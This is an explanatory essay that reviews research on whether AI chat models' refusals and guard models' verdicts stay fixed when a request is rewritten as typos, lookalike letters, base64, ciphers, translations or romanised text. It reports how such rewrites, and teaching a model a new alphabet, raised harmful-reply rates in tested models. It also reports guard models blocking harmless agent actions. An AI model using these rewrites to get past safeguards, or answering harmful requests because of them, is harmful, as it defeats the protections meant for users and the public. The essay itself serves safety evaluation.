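# Which rewritten inputs should an AI system's safety behaviour treat as the same?

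## What does it mean for a refusal to stay fixed when the input changes?

Developers of AI chat systems train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Many also run a guard model, a separate model that reads the user's input or the main model's output and labels it safe or unsafe. Either way, the decision should depend on what the user is asking for. But the models receive a string of characters, and a user can write the same request as many different strings.

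Take a harmless request, "How do I boil an egg?", and five other ways of sending it:

- with lookalike letters: "Hоw dо I bоil an egg?", where each о comes from the Cyrillic alphabet
- in base64, an encoding that rewrites any data as plain letters, digits and a few symbols: "SG93IGRvIEkgYm9pbCBhbiBlZ2c/"
- in German: "Wie koche ich ein Ei?"
- in Hindi, typed in Latin letters: "Anda kaise ubalein?"
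- reworded: "What's the way to make a boiled egg?"

A chat system should answer all six. If the request were for something its developer wants it to refuse, the system should presumably refuse all six, which current models do not always do. But some changes of form keep a request's meaning exactly and others shift it a little, and a system that ignores too many differences will refuse people who asked for something else. The problem is to say which changes of form, or transformations, should not change the decision.

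That decision, the verdict, may be to refuse, to comply, or to do something in between. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, had a judge model assess separately whether each reply declines, deflects or avoids the request and whether it contains harmful content that someone could use. A reply can do neither, for example by offering general remarks where the user wanted instructions.

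*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) treats a prompt as the sum of two signals, the intent behind it and its surface wording. This is a way of thinking about the problem; nobody has shown that a network keeps the two signals apart. Safety training pairs harmful prompts with refusals, and the model can learn to connect refusal with the wording instead of the intent, so it also refuses harmless prompts that share the wording. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes behavioural safety, which means refusing particular formulations, from structural safety, which means avoiding the harm itself however the user words the request.

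### Characters, scripts and domain names

Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard gives each character a number called a code point. The Latin small letter a is U+0061, and the Cyrillic small letter а, which looks the same in most fonts, is U+0430. Characters or strings that look alike but have different code points are called confusables. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025) also assigns every code point a script, or writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Arabic. A program can therefore detect that a word mixes two scripts, even though a person reading it may notice nothing odd.

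Domain names had this problem long before chat systems did. The system that looks up names such as wikipedia.org handles, in practice, only basic Latin letters, digits and the hyphen. Since 2003 a standard has let people use internationalized domain names (IDNs), which contain other characters. Software converts them into a plain-letter form called Punycode, so that "bücher" becomes "xn--bcher-kva". In 2001 two researchers at the Technion in Israel described how they had registered a version of microsoft.com with Cyrillic letters in it. A reader would take it for the familiar name, but a computer treats it as a different one. An organisation called a registry runs each top-level domain, such as .com, and sets which names people may register. Registries, browser makers and Unicode have all had to decide which strings count as the same, and there is a record of how well their decisions have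 worked.

### A rule for "counts as the same"

Mathematics has a standard tool for this. An equivalence relation, written x ~ y, is a rule for "counts as the same" with three properties: everything is equivalent to itself, order does not matter (if x ~ y then y ~ x), and sameness carries along a chain (if x ~ y and y ~ z then x ~ z). Such a rule sorts all inputs into separate groups called equivalence classes. Invariance is then the requirement that the verdict never differs within a class:

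**if x ~ y then verdict(x) = verdict(y)**

Suppose the rule is "ignore capital letters". Then "EGG", "Egg" and "egg" form one class. The easiest way to satisfy the requirement is to convert every input to one standard version of its class, the canonical form (here, all lower case), before judging it. Equivalent inputs then become the same string, so a judge that always gives identical strings the same verdict will treat them alike.

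Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, use an ideal model to define which inputs should be treated as the same. A mapping Φ on inputs is an invariance mapping if the ideal model would give x and Φ(x) the same output, apart from differences that do not matter for the task. Their example is an English sentence and its passive form. They mostly assume that applying Φ twice returns the original input, but they also allow a general version in which inputs fall into classes and the model must be consistent within each. Using the definition requires knowing what the ideal model would output. A mathematics problem comes with an answer key, but for a safety decision somebody has to settle the right verdict before anyone can say which rewrites preserve it.

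Having the same meaning also fits the three properties less well than differing only in capitalisation does, because transitivity is harder to guarantee. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which groups model answers by meaning, treats semantic equivalence as transitive in theory. But its algorithm sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the groups can depend on the order in which it compares the answers. This caused no noticeable problem in that work, where most cases were clear-cut. It is harder to dismiss when similarity is a matter of degree, as in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), which describes a scale from 0 to 5.

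A cut-off on a similarity scale does not give an equivalence relation. "How do I boil an egg?" is close to "How do I cook an egg in water?", which is close to "How do I cook an egg?", and a few more steps lead to "How do I cook?" If every close pair must receive the same verdict, then every request in the chain must receive it too. But if a chain connects a request that should be refused to one that should be answered, a system that judges both correctly must give different verdicts to the two requests in some close pair. Requiring the same verdict for all "similar enough" inputs is therefore too strong, and the requirement has to specify which transformations it covers.

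Measuring invariance is fairly easy once the pairs exist. *MrGuard* (2025), a study of guard models across languages, uses the share of translated pairs on which the model's label agrees. A refinement is necessary because models can give different verdicts on the very same input from one run to the next. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, study models that read a record of an AI agent's actions together with a written safety policy, and then label the record safe or unsafe. They hold the record fixed and reword the policy, but their arithmetic works just as well for reworded requests. Count a flip whenever the two verdicts differ, then subtract the rate at which verdicts flip when the identical prompt runs again:

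**excess flip rate = flip rate under rewriting − flip rate under rerunning**

A judge passes if the excess stays below a small tolerance for every rewrite that preserves the policy's content.

### The reply may change while the verdict stays

The output can change while the verdict stays fixed. Someone who asks about the egg in German, for example, should get an answer in German. An output is equivariant when it changes to match the change in the input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust ChatGPT when your Question is not in English*, write this as g(f(x)) = f(g(x)), where g is translation and f solves the task. Translating the question and then answering it should give the same result as answering it and then translating the answer. The reply to a translated request should therefore be equivariant, with an invariant verdict.

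Even equivariance fails for some tasks. Zhang and colleagues use the sentence "Astronauts work in a nice atmosphere", which contains a pun on the last word. Whether the sentence contains a pun can change with translation, because the pun may not survive. Similarly, a cover letter in Japanese follows different conventions from one in English. A system should help with both tasks in any language, so the verdict stays the same, but a tester who compares the text of two replies will find differences that have nothing to do with safety.

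A model can also be consistently wrong, as Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models*. They define the same consistency property for puzzles, code and mathematics. For example, if a Sudoku grid is rotated, its solution should rotate with it.

Their results also show why the requirement has to apply to individual pairs. When they renamed the variables in a set of mathematics problems, the result for one model, LLaDA-8B, changed on 17.9% of them, with 8.1% going from right to wrong and 9.8% from wrong to right. Because these changes mostly cancelled out, its overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 28.5% to 30.2%. A refusal rate can likewise stay nearly the same while individual requests switch between being refused and being answered.

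### The transformations, from slight to drastic

The table sets out the main transformations roughly in order of how much they disturb the text.

| Transformation | Example | Is there an exact way back? | Does the meaning surely survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode variants of one character | é as one code point, or as e plus a combining accent | Yes, to a standard form | Yes |
| Invisible characters | zero-width spaces between letters | Nearly always, by deletion | Yes, for the reader |
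| Lookalikes | Cyrillic о for Latin o | Only with a guess at the intended script | To the eye, yes; short strings can be ambiguous |
| Transliteration | Hindi in Latin letters | Under a formal scheme; not as people type | Usually |
| Encodings and ciphers | base64; shifting every letter by three places | Yes, given the rule and any key | Yes, for a reader who can decode |
| Translation | English into German | No | Usually |
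| Paraphrase | "What's the way to make a boiled egg?" | No | No |
| Splitting over several turns | one request in three messages | Yes, if joining the messages restores it | Only if the replies in between add nothing |

The Unicode variants are the only entirely safe case, because Unicode defines when two sequences represent the same character. Invisible characters are almost as safe. Deleting them all would restore an English sentence, but some other text needs them. Persian spelling uses one to keep neighbouring letters from joining, and another holds many compound emoji together.

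The right way to convert lookalike letters back depends on what the writer meant. Turning every Cyrillic о into a Latin one repairs the egg request but damages a message in Russian. The three Cyrillic letters "сор" spell a Russian word for litter, and on screen they are indistinguishable from the English "cop". A reader can tell which word is meant from the context in a long sentence, but may not be able to in a short string, such as a name.

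Transliteration can be exact when it follows a scheme. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Transliteration Guidelines* list reversibility among the aims of a good scheme, along with completeness, predictability and pronounceable results. But people typing on a phone follow no scheme, so their spellings vary and can be ambiguous. The Hindi in the egg example could equally end in "ubalen" or "ubaalen", and "kam" may mean "less" or "work".

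Encodings and ciphers don't fit the order of the table. Base64 text looks nothing like the original to a human reader, yet a few lines of code can recover the request letter for letter. A paraphrase reads like ordinary English, but the original wording can't be recovered from it. How strange an input looks is therefore a poor guide to whether it still means the same thing. The condition "for a reader who can decode" matters in practice, since a model may be able to decode a simple letter shift but fail at anything harder.

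Translation loses information in small amounts. The German "kochen" covers both boiling and cooking, so a question about how to boil an egg might come back into English as how to cook one. Some content does not translate at all. When researchers built the multilingual safety benchmark for *All Languages Matter* (2023), they removed sentences tied to Chinese culture by hand, then had professional translators put the questions into nine other languages.

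Zhou and colleagues measured how often rewritten requests keep their intent, using four new versions of each of 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks. A judge model rated the intent as intact in 93.8% of machine translations into Chinese, 94.1% of English sentences with Chinese noun phrases inserted, and 91.9% of paraphrases made by machine-translating the request into a distant language and back. The figure fell to 82.4% when they recast the request as an indirect or hypothetical question, because this sometimes softened it into an abstract one. Answering an abstract question may be proper, so counting that answer as a safety failure would be a mistake. These figures are approximate because the same judge also scored the models' replies, and no standard benchmark exists for checking whether a rewritten harmful request keeps its intent.

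Losses of this size compound when users apply several transformations in sequence. If each step preserved the intent 94% of the time, and the failures were independent, five steps would preserve it about 73% of the time. The formal rule still treats the final input as the same as the original.

Testers of language models on other tasks use metamorphic relations, which are rules for how an output should respond to a given change in the input. These rules let them test a model without knowing the correct answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists 191 such rules and reports more than 560,000 groups of tests using 36 of them. False alarms remained a major problem, and they are hard to eliminate because language is ambiguous. In safety tests, a changed verdict may therefore sometimes be due to a faulty rewrite rather than a fault in the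 model.

Splitting a request over several messages is a special case because the model also contributes to the conversation. If the user sends three fragments and the model reads them without replying, joining the fragments restores the original request. In an ordinary chat, the model replies after each message and the user builds on the reply, so no single message is exactly equivalent to the whole conversation.

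### Structural safety generalization

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed attempt to turn this into a safety requirement. The strong form requires that if a system responds safely to one input in a class of semantically equivalent inputs, it responds safely to all the others. The class may contain translations of a text, the same text sent in one message or several, or the same words as text and as a picture of text. A weak form limits research to attacks that keep the meaning, can be understood by people, work on several models, and work for many harmful goals without being tailored to each.

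The precise definition starts from a linking M, which pairs each input in one set of potentially harmful inputs with exactly one input in another. The English and Welsh versions of a list of requests would be an example. The linking is structural if every pair is semantically equivalent, and for that a pair x and y must meet two conditions:

1. They convey the same core meaning. Either their embeddings (the lists of numbers by which a model represents texts) are similar enough, or a reasonably specified transformation leads from one to the other.
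2. They are equally harmful: a yes-or-no classification of inputs as safe or unsafe gives both the same label.

A system is **M-link safe** if, for every linked pair, whenever it responds safely to either member, it also responds safely to the other. A safety mechanism solves the problem for a family of linkings, such as all translations, if it makes the system M-link safe for each of them. Broomfield and colleagues also propose such a mechanism, a guardrail that rewrites inputs into plain English as their canonical form.

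The two ways to meet the first condition are not equally good. Requiring similar embeddings means setting a cut-off on a scale, which brings back the problem of the chain. Specifying a transformation avoids that problem but requires an argument about what is "reasonable", and Broomfield and colleagues concede that no universal standard of semantic distance exists. The second condition is sensible because it excludes pairs in which the rewriting removed the harm. But applying it requires judging both inputs independently of their form, which the system under test may be unable to do, so in practice people have to supply the labels.

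M-link safety is weaker than invariance because it requires only that safe responses carry over. A system could answer a borderline but innocent question in English and refuse it in Tamil. It would pass because both responses are safe, even though its decision changed and the Tamil speaker got no help. Failing to understand a request can also count as safe. The scoring tool that Broomfield and colleagues used gives a zero both to a model that refuses and to one that cannot decipher the request.

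A model that refuses everything is M-link safe for every possible linking. A model that gives a harmful answer to every input in the two sets is also M-link safe, because it never gives the safe response that the guarantee depends on. Requiring full invariance does not rule out either model, since each always returns the same verdict.

Weng and colleagues met this loophole with their judges, since a judge that ignores the policy gives the same verdict however the policy is worded. They therefore added a test in which the verdict should change, replacing a strict policy with a lenient one and checking that the judge's labels shifted from unsafe towards safe. An equivalent test for requests pairs each harmful request with a benign one that resembles it and computes the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on the harmful requests minus the refusal rate on the benign ones. A model that refuses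 everything scores 0 (100 − 100), as does a model that refuses nothing (0 − 0).

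## How far do current models' decisions move when only the form changes?

In 2026 several research groups rewrote the same requests in different forms and compared what models did. Most groups tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The leading commercial models are more capable and often have further safeguards, so results from the small models may not apply to them. Three of the studies below cover commercial models.

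### Typing errors

A few typing errors are about the smallest change a user can make to a request. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested three small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) on 50 harmful requests from the public test set HarmBench and 50 ordinary ones. The models received each request without typos, then with about three typos of the kind people make when typing in a hurry, and then with a typo in every second word. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the replies to the misspelt versions with the reply to the clean one.

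The judge declined to assess one request, which left 294 comparisons for the harmful requests. The model switched between refusing and complying in 27 of these (9.2%). It switched to refusal 12 times and to compliance 15 times, so the overall refusal rate fell by only about one percentage point.

The switches to compliance came mainly from the heavier noise. For example, Llama refused a user's question about breaking into the Pentagon. With the typos added, it still said it could not assist, but then described the building's security measures. The reported switch rates under the heavier noise are 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen. With 49 harmful requests per model, that is about 22 switches. The whole experiment had only 15 switches to compliance, so the percentages presumably include switches to refusal as well.

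The models always output their most likely next word, so running a request twice should give nearly the same reply. But the comparison didn't include a trivial edit, such as an extra space, so some of the 27 switches might have happened after any change at all.

Light typos did more damage to a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and labels the user's request malicious or benign. David and colleagues trained and tested one on Llama with about 168,000 prompts from 29 datasets. At a setting where it wrongly flags 1% of benign requests, it caught 97.4% of malicious requests without typos and 85.4% of them with about three typos. This probe reads the model's state only at the end of the user's message, and most of the typos were close to that point. Probes that read the whole message lost at most half a percentage point with light typos. When every second word had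 a typo, they lost between 3.8 and 16.8 points, depending on how they combined what they read.

### Lookalikes, invisible characters and encodings

Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tested changes to the characters in a request. A program rewrote 300 harmful requests in six ways. Five open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters (two Gemma models, two Llama models and Mistral 7B) produced 10,500 replies to the originals and rewrites. A judge model sorted the replies into harmful compliance, safe responses, comprehension failures (the model misread the request or could not read it), and a few it could not classify.

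| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Emojis added | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| Invisible characters added | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Lookalike letters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Digits in place of letters, such as 3 for e | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Hybrid of several changes | 2.4% | 62.4% | 34.5% |
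| Base64, with an instruction to decode it | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

The models mostly failed to understand the base64 requests rather than refusing them. Of the 343 requests that drew a harmful reply in plain text, 299 led to comprehension failures in base64 and 34 to safe responses. If the judge had recorded only whether each reply was harmful, base64 would have looked like the safest form. The true share of comprehension failures may be somewhat lower, because the judge used that label more often than a human annotator did on the hardest forms.

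The upper rows of the table also need care, because Mistral 7B produced 85% of all the harmful replies. It complied with 91% of the plain requests, 98.7% of those with emojis and 82.3% of those with invisible characters. The other four models together gave harmful replies to 5.8% of the plain requests, 0.7% of those with emojis and 0.9% of those with invisible characters. Adding emojis therefore made Mistral slightly less safe and the other models considerably safer, but the pooled figure shows neither change.

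The overall rate also hides changes on individual requests. With emojis, 65 of the 343 harmful replies became safe and 26 harmless replies became harmful. About 6% of the 1,500 pairs therefore changed, while the overall rate differed by 2.6 points. Some of these changes are certainly chance, because each model answered each prompt once, with its usual randomness switched on. The rest can't be attributed to the emojis alone, because the emoji version also wrapped the request in a "how to" question. The invisible-character version did the same, and the lookalike version also included an emoji.

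Maddula had no harmless requests in the same forms, so these figures give no harm gap.

Small models often cannot read encoded text, so such an experiment doesn't show what happens when a model can. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) therefore taught models a new way of writing before testing them. In their main experiments, a fixed rule replaced each character with another. Five models learned the new form through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, and two others learned it from examples in the prompt. The models then received 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, another public test set, in plain text and in the new form. The researchers converted the replies back into ordinary text before scoring them.

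| Model | How it learned the new form | Harmful replies, plain text | Harmful replies, new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Fine-tuning | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 7B | Fine-tuning | 18.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuning | 3.7% | 67.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Fine-tuning | 80.3% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Examples in the prompt | 2.3% | 43.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Examples in the prompt | 0.0% | 12.0% |

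After its training, GPT-4.1 mini's ability to do ordinary tasks carried over to the new form much better than its refusals did. It scored 83% on 100 mathematics problems in plain text and 88% in the new form, and 89% and 90% on 100 science questions. On a test of general knowledge, its score fell from 63% in plain text to 53% in the new form. Before the training, it answered none of the test questions correctly in the new form and gave no harmful replies in it either.

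The fine-tuning figures overstate the effect of the change of form alone. About a tenth of the training examples in those runs were harmful and in the new form, which may have taught the models to comply in it. Fine-tuning also raised GPT-4.1 mini's rate of harmful replies in plain English from 0% to 13.3%. When Li and colleagues left the harmful examples out of Llama's fine-tuning, it still gave harmful replies 40.3% of the time in the new form, against 1.7% in plain text.

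The results for Gemini and Claude are closer to ordinary use because nobody changed the models themselves, though few users would teach a model a new alphabet unless they were trying to get round its refusals. Gemini's other decisions changed too. It sided with a user's mistaken opinion 52% of the time in plain text and 69% in the new form, and it gave stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions 2% of the time in plain text and 16% in the new form.

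In one experiment, encoding a request in a form small models could not read made them less likely to give a harmful reply. In the other, models that had learned to read the new form gave many more harmful replies. A safe test result on encoded text may therefore not hold for a successor model that reads it better.

### Other scripts and other languages

Many people write in a language other than English, or write their own language in Latin letters, with no wish to evade anything. The largest set of comparisons is *Minionese*, a benchmark of 18 languages. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, started from 385 harmful AdvBench requests and changed each in four ways:

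- translating it
- translating only the words that make it harmful, and leaving the rest in English
- translating it and then converting it to another script, usually Latin
- translating it, translating the result back into English, and translating that again

They sent these to three open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B) and counted every coherent reply that a judge model did not classify as a refusal.

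The results for plain translation depend heavily on how much training text is available in the language. Llama failed to refuse about 8% of requests on average across English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French. The figure was 97% for Zulu, 98% for Scottish Gaelic and 100% for Yoruba. Qwen reached 96% in Swahili and Aya 95%.

The form of the text also matters within a single language. Llama failed to refuse 15% of the requests in Hindi, 48% after the extra round of translation, and 99% when the Hindi was in Latin letters. Aya failed to refuse 14%, 51% and 98% of the requests in the same three forms of Korean. Translating only the harmful words reduced refusals less, but it did so in nearly every language. In Yoruba, for instance, Llama failed to refuse 82% of these requests and Aya 62%.

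These percentages don't measure how often models gave harmful help, because a model that misunderstands a request and gives an irrelevant reply has not refused and so counts as a failure. Ifebi and colleagues removed incoherent replies, but their filter checked for language, length and valid characters, so a fluent answer to the wrong question would pass. Misreading was so common among small models in Maddula's experiment that it may account for a good part of the figures for rare languages and romanised text.

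Qwen's result for Yoruba looks wrong. The share of requests it failed to refuse fell from 75% to 0% after they were converted to Latin letters. Standard Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so the conversion should have done little more than remove accents. Either the model is extremely sensitive to accents, or the prompts changed in some way that the description of the conversion does not explain.

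A gap also appears in a language with plenty of training text. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (2026) tested small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families in English and Italian, and most were less safe in Italian.

Translated test prompts may also differ from how people would phrase a harmful request in their own language. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, using two versions of each request in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected a machine translation to produce the first version, then rewrote it with local context and idiom, keeping the harmful intent, to produce the second. The models were again open-weight, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

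Oppong and colleagues considered automatic judges too unreliable in these languages to count refusals in the replies, so they calculated the probability that a model would produce one of a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". The average probability was 1.05% for the literal translations and 1.15% for the adapted ones. In Hausa it was 3.57% and 3.95%, and in the other three languages it was close to 0.2%.

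This probability is better understood as a lower limit on refusal, because a model can also refuse in words that are not on the list or in another language, and the outputs did often switch language, repeat themselves or break down. The paper instead reads it as a failure to refuse in 99% of cases. The figures do suggest that cultural adaptation made little difference, although both were so close to zero that they left little room for a difference. Native speakers who read the outputs found at least one clear failure, a fluent Swahili reply from Mistral that helped with a harmful request.

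Commercial models give a different picture. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent 315 harmful requests in ten languages to 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most models at several levels of randomness, for 61 configurations in all, and collected ten replies to each prompt, or 1.9 million replies. The share of unsafe replies across all ten languages was as follows:

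| Family | Unsafe replies, safest to least safe configuration |
|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% |

Some models were less safe in English than in rarer languages. Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest rate of unsafe replies in English, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration and two of the five for Claude. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models, however, tended to do worst in Swahili or Javanese.

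Weaker comprehension of Bengali doesn't seem to explain Grok's results. Zhang, Patel and colleagues used another model to look for replies that showed incomprehension. It found them in only 2.2% of cases, and correcting for them changed the rates by less than one percentage point. On a second set of prompts, 22 of the 53 configurations did worst in English, the same number as on the first set, but several GPT configurations had joined the group and some of the Grok ones had dropped out. So a commercial model's refusals can shift with language in either direction, and knowing the language isn't enough to predict which.

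This study also shows that the test prompts themselves can distort a comparison. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali checked 945 translations and found noticeable problems in 11%. In one case, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". A judge model also rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. The study counts refusals of these requests as safe, although they are over-refusals. On average, however, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a particular request was to handle safely in another language than in English.

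Developers publish their own refusal figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless replies to harmful requests sent in a single message, and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Overall rates like these cannot rule out a gap between languages. Suppose 90% of a test is in English, where a model fails on 1% of requests, and 10% is in a language where it fails on 20%. The overall failure rate is only 2.9%.

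The cards also show that the decision a user sees depends on more than the model. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's safety instructions than through direct access to the programming interface without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of the same model, with Fable having extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Such safeguards could catch a rewritten request that the model misses, but the rewriting could also cause them to misjudge it.

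### Guard models

Flips are easier to count in a guard model, because it returns a label instead of a long reply. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or online banking. Before each action, the guard receives the user's request and the record so far, and allows or blocks the action. The test contains 1,220 such steps from 58 user requests. The researchers translated only the request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and kept everything else identical. The correct verdict therefore stays the same, and any change in a guard's verdict comes from either the translation or noise.

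The placebo used to measure noise is a version of the English request with an extra space at the end and any double spaces reduced to one. A reader wouldn't notice these changes, but they slightly alter the model's input. Subtracting the flips they cause gives the placebo-adjusted flip rate.

This is the excess flip rate from the previous section with a stricter baseline. A placebo measures the model's reaction to a meaningless edit as well as its randomness, which is all that rerunning the identical prompt measures.

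Two of the guards show why subtracting the placebo rate matters. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili but only 1.6% under the placebo, so translation itself had a large effect. gpt-oss-120b changed a similar share, between 12.4% and 14.9%, when the request was reworded in English, but it also changed 12.7% under the placebo, so rewording itself had almost no effect.

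To compare with translation, Demirkiran and Ernstberger also reworded the requests in English in six ways: one with typos, four in different styles, and one paraphrased by a person. The table gives the averages for some of the guards, in percentage points. The last four are small models trained specifically to judge agents' actions.

| Guard | Flips under placebo | Extra flips, English rewording | Extra flips, translation |
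|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (three languages) | 1.7 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| GLM 5.2 (three languages) | 6.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8 | +1.4 | +3.9 |
| Safiron 8B | 0.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 4.5 | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 2.4 | +1.8 | +4.3 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 1.6 | +3.5 | +7.7 |

Every guard whose decisions moved noticeably moved more under translation than under rewording, and the specialised guards moved most. The shifts were also larger for rarer languages. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average shift was 1.5 points for French and 4.4 for Amharic. Some individual cases were much more extreme. When a user asked for a highly rated hotel in Paris, TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's steps if the request was in English and 92% if it was in Turkish.

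A flip rate does not show whether the new verdicts are better or worse. Guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly erred towards blocking harmless actions. Nemotron 3.5 30B, for example, blocked 5.0 percentage points more of them when the request was in Amharic. The guards that let significantly more attacks through all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The worst of these, Nemotron Nano 9B, caught 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks in Amharic. ShieldAgent became more accurate under translation because it blocked fewer harmless actions than in English, where it had blocked 44% of them.

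Gemini scored perfectly because the record of the agent's actions was enough for it to decide in this test, so the language of the user's request could make no difference. When the researchers removed the request from its input, Gemini returned the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. That is harmless here, but it doesn't show that Gemini would judge a request consistently across languages if the verdict depended on it.

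Nobody who ran the experiment reads Swahili or Amharic, so the team checked those versions by translating them back into English and using judge models. They did not run Claude or GLM in these two languages, where the small guard models' decisions changed most. The 1,220 steps come from only 58 requests, so a few unusual requests can shift the averages.

### Which invariances roughly hold

The evidence for invariance is strongest for typos and rewording in English, at least for capable guards. These changes moved their verdicts by less than one point beyond the placebo, and moved those of most small guards by less than two. The evidence is thinner for chat models' refusals. Small chat models switched between refusing and complying on 9% of harmful requests after typos, mostly heavy ones, and no comparable experiment with a placebo covers the commercial models.

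Translating requests into a widely used language barely affected the strongest guard models, but it did affect smaller ones, and most of the small chat models in the Italian comparison became less safe. In rarer languages, small models' decisions do change, but it is hard to tell by how much because the models also misread requests. Commercial models also behave differently across languages, and some are safer in languages other than English.

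Models fail most clearly on text that they can read but that looks unlike ordinary writing. Gemini 3 Flash went from 2% harmful replies to 43% once it had learned a new alphabet from its prompt. The small models refused almost no requests in romanised Hindi and Korean, which may be the same kind of failure, depending on how many of the requests they understood. The verdicts for base64 and similar encodings on small models are inconclusive, because most of the replies were not decisions about the request.

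## Do models fail to read a rewritten request, or read it and fail to act on it?

Many of the failure rates in the previous section are hard to interpret because the models may not have understood the requests. If a model cannot read requests rewritten in a certain way, training it to refuse more of them would not address the cause. A model that can read them should not judge them differently just because they were rewritten.

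### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed an explanation called mismatched generalization, which much later work starts from. Developers first train a model on an enormous variety of text, then teach it to refuse using a smaller and less varied set of examples. The model can therefore learn to follow instructions in forms that the safety examples never covered.

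*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* reports a test of 32 harmful requests on leading models of early 2023. Replies were sorted by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear replies, with the unclear group including replies where the model had not understood the request. GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests in plain text, but 34% when the request was in base64 and the prompt asked for a base64 reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is less capable, was safer in that second condition. It answered only 3%, because 91% of its replies were unclear. Much of the effect on GPT-4 came from encoding the reply. When only the request was in base64, it answered 9% and refused 88%.

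These models still mostly could not read ROT13, a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. With it, 62% of GPT-4's replies and 91% of Claude v1.3's were unclear. Wei and colleagues thought a later model might learn to read it, and that each such new ability would give safety measures more to cover.

### Two explanations for a missing refusal

Later researchers have offered two explanations for why models fail to refuse rewritten requests. Refusal may depend on the script or language of the safety examples, in which case we would expect a model to understand a rewritten request and give a harmful answer. Or the model may not understand the request, so nothing prompts it to refuse, and we would expect most of its replies to be irrelevant.

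Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, found evidence that models can fail to understand a request. Two of the models they tested, PALO and PARROT, accept both images and text, and gave unsafe replies to between 24% and 33% of harmful text requests in widely used languages such as English and French. PALO's rate was only 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, but it rarely refused in those languages either, and often described pictures that did not exist or repeated filler text. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure".

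A third model, Qwen3-VL, was trained on many languages at every stage and showed the reverse pattern, with 3% unsafe replies in English and 16% in Bengali. We would expect this if safety gaps appear once a model can read the language. But Qwen3-VL differs from the other two models in much more than its languages, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Direct tests of comprehension also find large losses in lower-resource languages. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. The loss depends on the model as well as the language. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Qwen3 32B's comprehension rate fell from 99% in English to 8% in Yoruba, while Gemini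 2.0 Flash's rate in Yoruba was 92%.

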